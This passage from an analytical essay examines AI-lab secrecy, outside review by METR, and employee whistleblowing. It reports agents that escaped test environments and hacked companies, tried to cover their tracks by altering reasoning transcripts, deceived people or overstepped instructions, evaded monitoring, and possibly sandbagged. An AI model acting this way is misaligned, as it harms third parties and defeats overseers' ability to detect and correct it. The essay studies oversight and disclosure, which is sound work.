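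Delaying a paper that would help competitors may slow the spread of capability advances, which Yudkowsky would welcome. But publishing a safety finding, such as that Gemini is less safe than a rival, would mainly endanger Google's reputation. If the same reviewers can block both kinds of paper, they don't have to admit whether they are holding back capability advances or protecting the company's reputation.

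Some safety reports also came late or not at all that spring. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google had promised such disclosures at a summit in Seoul the year before. A spokesperson replied that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Until the safety results appeared, outsiders had only Google's assurance that it had done the tests. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reports that the results came weeks after the model and that OpenAI published no such report for GPT-4.1.

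Since then, Anthropic has begun publishing periodic reports on the risks of its models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of these reports, credits the August edition in his *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) with revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose. The company still redacts passages to protect its intellectual property. OpenAI has also published accounts of its own failures in 2026. Both companies seem to be saying more about what goes wrong than they did in early 2025, but not much more about how they train their models.

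### Models and tests that stay inside

Model cards normally describe models that a company has decided to release. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, objected that many companies' safety policies were built around testing before public release. Such tests suit products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger their buyers, but a powerful AI model could do harm while only its developer is using it.

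Anthropic's August 2026 report disclosed a model of this kind, called Model 2 and intended only for internal use. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic judged it somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5 model. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. On a broader index of capability, Model 2 led by only about a month of normal progress. This was roughly the kind of disclosure Kokotajlo had proposed, but the public could not run the model to check the scores.

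Companies may also run a model internally under different conditions from those in their published tests. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a briefing by Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI. Chan said that models inside the laboratories have not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that companies had not applied some safeguards to them. If so, a published evaluation could be accurate about the product but a poor guide to the model the company's own staff were using.

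Outsiders who design safety tests have trouble learning whether their work is useful. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of prompts with a method of scoring a model's answers. The interviewees hoped, among other things, that their benchmarks would help compare models across the industry and hold developers accountable, but they often did not know whether anyone used them. One had posted a benchmark online, presented it at a conference and talked to people about it, and still could not tell whether any developer had adopted it.

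Interviewees who worked in industry said they relied on other methods for their own products, including user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). One interviewee thought companies often publicised safety benchmarks for public relations.

A sample of five people, recruited through social media and the researchers' contacts, cannot show how common these experiences are. The companies may also be right to prefer their own tests, since public benchmarks go out of date and their questions can end up in training data. But if companies do not explain why a published test is inadequate, its makers cannot correct it, and others may keep trusting its scores.

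### Safety hoarding

*On closed-door AI safety research* is mainly about safety hoarding. It gives reasonably good evidence that companies leave safety research unpublished, but its explanation of why is much more tentative.

Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that OpenAI had not published most of its safety work, which mainly concerned practical dangers such as abuse, self-harm and biological weapons. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, said that the company did publish most of its research relevant to human extinction. Both statements could be true, since they describe different kinds of work. Gao added that other staff might feel more pressure than he did. Steven Adler, another former employee, recalled meeting resistance on a few projects when he tried to publish research that drew attention to extinction risks.

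The essay's author also questioned current and former employees. A former policy researcher at OpenAI said getting approval to publish had come to take more steps, and that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. A former member of its disbanded Superalignment team, which had studied how to control AI more capable than people, remembered being mostly free to publish. At Anthropic, one senior researcher said the policy was to publish safety research even when it hurt the company commercially, though not all of it was published. Another said researchers were generally very free to publish but had to weigh a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

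The essay then speculates about motives. A company might want to be known as the only safe laboratory, or might expect stricter laws and hope to comply before its rivals can. It might delay publishing until the public cares more about safety and will give it more credit. It might also hide an effective safety method that costs too much to use, because critics would ask why the company wasn't using it.

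The essay also gives innocent reasons why AI companies leave work unpublished. Good papers take a long time to write, and staff under pressure to release products put their own company's needs first. Much safety engineering consists of small improvements that nobody thinks worth a paper. Some findings would help competitors build stronger models or help criminals defeat safeguards, and an early result might cause false alarm. Another concern is that models trained on papers about misbehaving AI could learn to misbehave. The author expects benign reasons to explain most of the unpublished work.

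None of these witnesses identifies a safety method that a company withheld to beat a rival. Several of them, along with the former DeepMind researchers, describe reluctance to publish something that would make the company look bad. There is therefore better evidence that companies suppress bad news than that they hoard good methods. Suppressing bad news may also be the more serious problem for error correction, because a competitor can invent its own version of a method but may not think to look for a fault that nobody has mentioned.

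Hoarding safety research could conceivably have benefits. If less careful companies cannot copy a rival's safety work, they may have to build their own safety teams, which would understand the methods better and employ people who might otherwise work on capabilities. But the industry would then be paying several teams to solve the same problem, and a company might leave the problem unsolved instead.

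### Competitors that share

Self-driving car companies offer clearer evidence of hoarding. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports an April 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, who interviewed people in the industry about why companies seldom share crash data. Interviewees saw safety knowledge as private and a competitive advantage. One called the data "the new gold", because the first company to solve a problem would be the first to reach the market. Some also worried that sharing data would reveal how their machine-learning systems worked.

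Makers of language models probably have less motive to withhold safety knowledge than makers of driverless cars. A company cannot put driverless cars on the road until it can show that they are safe, so safety knowledge is a large part of what it has to sell. An AI company can usually release a chatbot without passing any comparable test. If governments made approval depend on safety, withholding that knowledge could become more profitable, unless they also required companies to share what they learned.

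Competitors can also share information without publishing it. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023, drew up an agreement whose signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. According to the same essay, they agreed to share information on "threats, vulnerabilities, and capability advances unique to frontier AI". The capabilities of concern include model autonomy, a model's ability to act on its own.

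The published description does not appear to cover remedies, so a member might have to warn the others that models could now act autonomously in some dangerous way without having to tell them how to control such a model. It is also unclear how binding the agreement is or who would enforce it. Still, the arrangement fits the argument for closure fairly well, since companies can warn one another without telling the public or hostile governments. The arrangement also makes the spread of safety findings hard to measure, because an unpublished finding may have reached every member of the forum.

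### A training fault at two companies

One fault can be traced from one company to another through public records. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text, called a chain of thought, for signs that a model intends to misbehave. This works only if training has not taught the model how its reasoning should look. During reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and a grader, which may be a program or another model, scores each attempt. If the grader can see the reasoning, a model that writes "I will cheat here" may lose points. It could then learn to keep cheating without writing about it.

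On 7 April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let the code that assigned rewards see Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know how much the error had changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it was plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets.

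Insiders with full access missed the error while training three models, despite a warning. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, pointed out in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic had already found a separate and much smaller error of the same kind in Opus 4.6. Graders had also been able to see the reasoning of an older model, Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. Redwood guessed that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable check would have taken one person a couple of weeks. It suggested changing the reasoning in a sample of attempts and seeing whether the score changed.

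OpenAI had made the mistake too, although Redwood applauded the company in the same post for seemingly avoiding it. Redwood had heard that people at OpenAI were working hard to prevent it, and OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their bad intentions. OpenAI built a system to detect when graders were shown a model's reasoning, ran it over past training, and found that they had seen the reasoning of several recent models. Value the Markets' *Understanding the Recent AI Grading Issues at OpenAI* reported the findings on 9 May, 32 days after Anthropic's disclosure.

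Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* attributes OpenAI's discovery to the new detection system but does not explain why OpenAI built it. The dates fit the possibility that Anthropic's admission led OpenAI to look, but work on the system may have begun before April. The review does not mention any similar search at Google, Meta or xAI.

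The episode shows that outsiders could not have found the fault themselves. Redwood's specialists read models' reasoning closely, and they still praised a company that had the same problem. When Anthropic reported its error, Redwood thanked it for being open but also published a post with "inadequate processes" in the title. A company that noticed this contrast might decide not to disclose its next mistake.

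OpenAI showed Redwood a draft of its findings before publishing them and added answers to Redwood's most important questions. OpenAI had concluded that the exposure probably did little damage, because seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores and a measure of how well the reasoning revealed misbehaviour stayed fairly constant. The reviewer mostly agreed, saying the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had caused.

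The remaining doubt was about effects too rare to change the average measurements. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5% of attempts. If the model had mentioned a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of those attempts and lost points each time, it might have learned never to mention the goal. Whether so little pressure could have this effect depends partly on how much reinforcement learning OpenAI had done, which OpenAI left out because the figure is commercially sensitive.

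Separating safety findings from capability advances is therefore harder than it looks. Anthropic and OpenAI could describe the fault without helping anyone build a stronger model, but to judge how serious it was at OpenAI, readers needed a fact about training that could help a competitor. The reviewer added that the published evidence would not convince someone who suspected OpenAI of reporting facts selectively.

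### Break-ins during testing

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Gioino recounts that Fortune covered the disclosure on 20 July, reported a day later that the attackers were OpenAI models that had left a test environment, and by 29 July was reporting that the agents had also broken into a second company.

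The victim therefore disclosed the attack before the public knew who was responsible. OpenAI's own August report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag what the agents were doing. The company also said it had deliberately left safeguards off during the test. In late September it disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

On 31 July Fortune reported that Claude models had hacked three companies during testing, while running without the monitoring that Anthropic uses on its public versions. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic found the break-ins, among 141,006 affected test runs, only when the events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past records.

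This is better evidence for the value of disclosure than the grading error, because the cause is known. After OpenAI's failure became public, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases, and the result was public ten days after the first reports named OpenAI. Anthropic already had the records and could have searched them earlier, but three cases in 141,006 are easy to miss if nobody is looking. If the incident had stayed secret, Anthropic might have taken much longer to look.

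Meta made a similar disclosure. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in the journal *Science*, computer security researcher Thorsten Holz credits all three companies with reporting what had happened, but argues that "outside those labs, there was no way to discover, reproduce, or verify" it.

That is slightly too strong for the first incident, since Hugging Face discovered the attack on its own systems. But a victim can normally see only that someone broke in and what they did there. Outsiders needed the developer's records to learn why a model attacked, what safeguards were missing and whether it had tried before. They also had to trust the developer's count of incidents, because they could not tell whether a company that reported two break-ins had found a third.

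Even the records may be unreliable. At the briefing Gioino attended, Sam Manning, Chan's colleague at GovAI, said that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to cover their tracks and modify the transcripts of their reasoning. Chan described the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records as "super, super unreliable". OpenAI faced this difficulty, and an outside reviewer with full access would have faced it too.

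## What outside reviewers learned inside AI companies

The most direct test of whether secrecy hides errors is to let outsiders into a company, because anyone can then compare the outsiders' conclusions with what the company had already published. Several frontier developers have let in outside reviewers, usually from METR. The results are not a fair sample, since each company chooses whom to admit, and one with serious problems to hide would presumably admit nobody. Many of the results also concern Anthropic, whose risk reports METR has reviewed at least five times since October 2025.

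### METR's pilot with four companies

In February and March 2026, METR studied whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought. Each company also answered questions about the model's abilities, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report, for which each company decided what non-public information METR could use.

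METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. It also found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to look as if they had. Some of the evidence came from incidents that companies had reported to METR privately. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR says this access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

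The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They could still remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without notice.

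Any company could also withdraw silently until it approved the release of its information. Since METR wrote the private reports first, a company could apparently have read METR's verdict and then left. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company did so. Drug companies had a similar freedom when they chose which trials to publish, although METR at least disclosed this option to its readers.

METR also disclosed that it depends on good relations with the companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. It said it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, too. Leaving out a claim one can't defend is good practice, and METR stands by its conclusions. But a reviewer who didn't need the companies' goodwill might have investigated such claims further, and comparisons might have given the weakest company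 a reason to improve.

### Room for surprises

Ajeya Cotra, who ran the pilot for METR, described another limit in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026). Every question needed an obvious connection to the risk of misaligned AI, so METR had to work out its argument first and then ask for the facts it needed. For example, METR could ask whether a model reasoned in "neuralese", an internal code that people cannot read, instead of in English, and all four companies said that their models did not. But it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, even though the answer might have suggested better questions. Cotra concluded that there was no room to discover "unknown unknowns".

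Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers before METR received them. For months afterwards, until the companies finished their redactions, only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. When the group could talk to a wider range of peers, many new considerations and ways of framing the problem came up. Confidentiality therefore made the review worse even where the companies had answered every question.

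The training fault described earlier, in which graders saw models' reasoning, shows that prepared questions can at best reveal what a company knows about itself. METR's evidence included statements by the companies that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. A company could say so truthfully and still have done it by accident, as Anthropic and OpenAI both found they had. Somebody had to search the training records to find the accident.

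### Total research transparency

Cotra would ideally replace this arrangement with a scheme from *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's 2026 proposal for how the United States should handle superintelligence. *Plan A* calls for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly, so that neither has to fear the other will cut corners. To make this possible, it proposes "total research transparency", which roughly means that anyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and run any experiment that an AI researcher can run.

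Under the scheme, nobody could view or copy model weights directly, including the researchers who work on them, and customers' data would stay private. But it goes much further toward openness than the monitored access for ten thousand outsiders that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had proposed a year earlier.

Cotra argues that with transparency, outsiders would no longer have to predict which facts will matter, and could discuss their ideas with anyone from the first day. Enforcement would also be simpler, because regulators could write a vague principle without specifying every exception and rely on technically informed outsiders to notice when a company violated its spirit. Cotra thinks competitors' researchers would be especially good at this, since they have the most relevant expertise and a reason to complain. Transparency would also make it much harder for a company to train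 a model to be secretly loyal to the company and then sell that model to a government.

She concedes two very large drawbacks. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up nearly all their valuable intellectual property, and the United States would have to surrender much of its lead over China. She expects the world to settle for something more limited, based on outside auditors.

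The race models suggest that transparency without the treaty could be dangerous, because rivals who learned that they were nearly level might cut back on safety to get ahead. A company that adopted the scheme alone would also be giving its methods to competitors who had promised nothing in return. The treaty would have to stop people outside it from using the published methods too, and this would become harder as computing power got cheaper.

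Cotra's experience is good evidence that the pilot's rules hindered reviewers, but it does not show that reviewers need everything to be public. Much of her complaint is about the terms of METR's access. A reviewer who worked inside the company, could ask open-ended questions and had a few trusted colleagues to argue with could avoid many of these problems while keeping the company's secrets. She is enthusiastic about embedded assessments for that reason, though she maintains that anything less than total transparency would make AI systems harder to trust.

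### Public and private versions of Anthropic's reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic allow a closer comparison, because Anthropic writes a public report and shows reviewers a fuller one. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without its redactions, and both organizations revised their documents during the review. The review covered the risk that a model would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe.

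For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, METR read five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. Three weeks after the original report, Anthropic also gave METR a revised version, and METR expected the public text to change to match it.

The clearest mistake, which came to light in May 2026, was in a report by Anthropic on the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Anthropic had argued that the risk was very low, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as negative. METR also objected that the sample was too small, the response options were too coarse and the wording was likely to affect the results. Anthropic had overlooked the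 possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests had found the model incapable of research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic was expected to revise the public report, so in this case review led to a fairly small correction.

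A more worrying difference appeared in October, when *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. The reviewers read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

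Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. If safeguards are keeping the risk low, a more capable model may be safe too, but if the main reason is limited capability, each improvement removes some of the protection. Readers of the public report had less reason to suspect that the low risk depended mainly on the models' limits.

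Anthropic had the right to veto that review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions when the company checked the text. A veto can still influence what people write, but this one evidently did not stop METR from publishing an unwelcome judgement.

Reviewers tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor AI agents and found weaknesses in both, according to METR and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

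Outside review can also expose a mistake before the reviewer has read anything. In August, after Anthropic had disclosed the three break-ins that occurred during testing, its staff began collecting records to show METR and noticed a set that the original search had missed. They already had access to these records but had not needed to gather them until METR was going to review them. One of the records contained a fourth incident, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

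### An embedded assessment of research speed

METR's longest recorded stay ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, when the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

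METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmark results. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

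Anthropic's public August report had already described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

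The gap between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, and nothing in the public statement was false, but the statement left out Anthropic's uncertainty. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. When a company is deciding whether its models have crossed such a threshold, it matters a good deal whether its estimate is safely below the threshold or just under it.

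Inside access probably changed what reviewers concluded as well as how they worded it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Mowshowitz (2026) notes that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. The internal models rule that out. He also reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so embedded reviewers can be surprised, at least by the answer to a question they planned to ask. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because people inside the laboratories had been saying much the same thing in public. In his view, outsiders had already heard this conclusion but declined to believe it until somebody independent checked.

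### DeepMind's safety case, reviewed from outside

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. According to the safety case, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation to do severe harm, and tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have enough of both.

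*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review in which six reviewers spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from what DeepMind had published.

They disputed the first step by citing two accidents. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, people with permission to change an important system caused the damage without any stealth, and ordinary controls failed to stop them. An AI with the same permission might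 do similar damage with a single change.

The CrowdStrike outage is a better example of severe harm than Knight Capital's loss. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. Knight Capital lost far less than that, while the CrowdStrike outage did an estimated $2 billion or more of damage in the United Kingdom alone.

On the second step, the reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the underlying abilities. DeepMind had also not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. The reviewers could not tell what "internal deployment" covered. If it meant all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search and Android, a mistake could do far more damage than one confined to a research team.

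So reviewers found serious gaps in an important argument from outside the company, which supports publishing safety cases. DeepMind deserves credit for making this possible by publishing its tests and unusually clear reasoning. But Barrett and colleagues had to reconstruct the risk analysis and the description of the system, which DeepMind may well have had already. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. They also could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on releasing the model or had written it as research. They suggest many changes but do not report that DeepMind made any.

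### Who controls what reviewers publish

In September 2026 Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed the same principle days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

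The companies feared that embedded reviewers would carry trade secrets to rivals. The safeguards under discussion included having employees watch the reviewers work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Both would make leaks less likely, but an engineer may be less frank with a reviewer while a colleague listens, and a reviewer who knows only one company has trouble recognising what is unusual about it. Few people are also qualified to do the work, and METR has examined both companies this year.

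A third person told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. The reinforcement learning figure that OpenAI withheld when it described its training fault was an earlier example. A larger one followed in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

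That reason is believable. According to Mowshowitz, METR had seen measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used for each, and forecasts for a future model. A competitor would learn a great deal from this information, so anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument for closure should want it kept private. But how fast a company is advancing is probably the hardest question to answer without it.

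METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, which is more than they knew after the pilot, but they still can't check METR's judgement. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to put it together. More readers would help most with this kind of evidence. One careful person can correct a miscounted survey answer, but interpreting ambiguous measurements benefits from people who disagree about what they mean.

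### A graded standard for safety claims

Some researchers would rather build confidential review into ordinary scientific publishing. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, already asks authors about the code and data behind their results. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, want the conference to set a stricter rule for papers that claim a powerful model is safe enough, adequately protected or below a danger threshold. Authors would list every such claim, state its scope, identify the material needed to check it and place it in one of three tiers.

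| Tier | When it applies | What authors must provide | What the paper may claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Release adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, data or substitutes, and instructions for repeating the test | Full empirical support |
| Controlled | Release would be risky, but confidential review is possible | Private access for a panel or approved auditors, and a public summary with reasons for redactions | Strong but qualified support |
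| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public explanation of why | Context only, with no claim that a model is below a threshold or fit for release |

Under the restricted tier, a company may keep its evidence completely secret, but it then cannot use that evidence as scientific support for releasing a model. Reviewers could challenge the tier an author chose, so a company could not declare everything too dangerous to show.

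Some of the cases above show where the rule would help. A confidential panel with the original survey responses could have noticed that Anthropic had miscounted a missing answer. A panel could also have seen how much reinforcement learning OpenAI had done and kept the figure from competitors. At present, a paper can summarise a test for biological weapons risk in a few sentences and omit the procedure. Under the proposal, its authors would have to show somebody the procedure or weaken the claim.

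DeepMind's safety case shows what a reproducibility standard would miss. DeepMind had released its tests, so outsiders could rerun them and might well have got the same scores. The more serious problem was the assumption that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. Rerunning the tests will not expose an assumption like that, so someone has to challenge the reasoning directly. The standard could even make a paper look sounder than it is, if readers thought a label showing that the tests were disclosed also meant that the reasoning was good.

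The proposal also covers only papers submitted to the conference. Anthropic publishes its risk reports on its own website, as other companies do with their model cards, and NeurIPS cannot penalise a company for that. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies cite conference research to support their safety claims and that other conferences tend to copy NeurIPS's rules. That may give the standard some influence over time. Meanwhile, a company that finds the standard burdensome could publish fewer papers, which would be a poor result given how many approvals DeepMind's researchers reportedly need already.

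### How much of the benefit confidential review keeps

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that confidential review is necessary because public transparency is not enough. Many details are legitimately secret, and most readers lack the expertise to interpret them. Financial auditors already study a company's private records and publish conclusions that others can rely on. The paper proposes four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lowest, which Brundage and colleagues considered the best current practice in January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

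The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of how much outside review can help. With a fifth of flaws invisible, one outside team with good access provided half of the gain that an unlimited crowd could. A second team, equally good and working independently, would raise that to three quarters. On these invented figures, two good confidential reviews provide most of the benefit of full openness in finding errors, with a much smaller risk of misuse.

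The real reviews support this only in part. Reviewers with access did find things the public could not have, including the withheld examples and the acceleration in Anthropic's internal models. They mostly confirmed the companies' conclusions but found the reasons weaker than the companies had claimed, so there is no sign so far that a public report concealed an imminent disaster. But METR carried out most of these reviews. If its staff share a blind spot, or ask every company the same questions, a second review by METR is worth much less than the arithmetic suggests. There therefore seems to be a stronger case for admitting another organisation than for admitting METR again.

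Confidential review does less to spread safety findings. METR may know how four companies monitor their agents, but it needs each company's permission to reveal what it learned there, and in the pilot it avoided inviting comparisons between them. If one company had solved a problem that troubled another, METR could not have published the solution without the first company's permission.

It also does little to make companies fix problems. The FDA could refuse to approve a drug, whereas METR can only publish its opinion. Brundage and colleagues propose sending unredacted audit reports to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators, but not to competitors. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version of METR's November assessment. Either step would give the evidence to people who can demand changes.

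Independence remains a problem even when reviewers get all the access they want. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, requiring a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry, and setting standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. METR refuses payment, which addresses one of these concerns. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who reviews them, so a reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

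## What employees can and cannot report

Employees can report mistakes that a company would not choose to show an outside reviewer such as METR. METR enters by invitation and for a limited time, while employees are there every day. They watch the training runs, read the internal messages and know which warnings their managers ignored.

Closure can stop such a report at several points. Siloed staff may see only part of the problem, or none of it. Staff at Oak Ridge could not have reported the danger there, because nobody had told them enough to recognise it. An employee who does see a problem may have signed a confidentiality agreement that forbids them to describe it. Whoever hears the report may not know enough to judge it. If an engineer had told a journalist about Anthropic's chain-of-thought error before the company disclosed it, the journalist would probably not have known how serious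 it was.

The fewer test results and incident records a company publishes, though, the more its employees matter as a source of information. If it releases almost nothing, they may be the only people outside its management who know about a failure. If AI replaces many human researchers, as Kokotajlo expects, there will be fewer employees to report failures just as their reports become more important.

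### OpenAI's exit agreements

The clearest case of an AI company using contracts to keep former staff quiet comes from OpenAI. *We Must Put an End to AI’s Culture of Secrecy* (Revanur, 2024) reports that, until that spring, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and not to reveal that promise. Those who refused risked losing all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned.

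Because of the second promise, someone who noticed that former employees rarely criticised OpenAI could not tell whether those employees were satisfied or silenced by the first.

Kokotajlo left in April 2024 without signing, and expected to lose equity he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth. On 17 May the news site Vox published the terms. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company was removing the language from its exit documents. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Within a week OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not hold them to the promise.

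Outsiders could check this specific fault because journalists had the contracts. OpenAI corrected it within days of publication, after leaving it in place for years. But the correction only freed former staff to criticize the company. They still had to keep its secrets, so they could get into legal trouble for producing evidence that it had been careless.

On 4 June 2024 a group of employees took up that remaining problem in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them were current or former staff of OpenAI and two were from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower protections did not help much, in their view, because those focus on illegal activity and no law yet covered many of the risks that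 worried them. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish critics by withholding vested equity;
2. to give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise;
3. to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise concerns in public as long as they protect trade secrets;
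4. not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The second request would help with outsiders' lack of knowledge, because an expert organisation could judge a technical claim that would baffle a journalist. The fourth is the most demanding, because a company would have to tolerate the loss of secrets when an employee thinks the internal process has failed. The signatories accepted that staff should first try an adequate anonymous channel, once one existed. OpenAI replied that it already had ways for staff to raise concerns, including an anonymous hotline.

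Platformer complained that the signatories called OpenAI reckless without offering many details. The letter does give few details, but people who have promised to keep a company's secrets can hardly publish them in an open letter. Readers could not tell which signatories had no evidence and which were not allowed to share it.

### Two resignations

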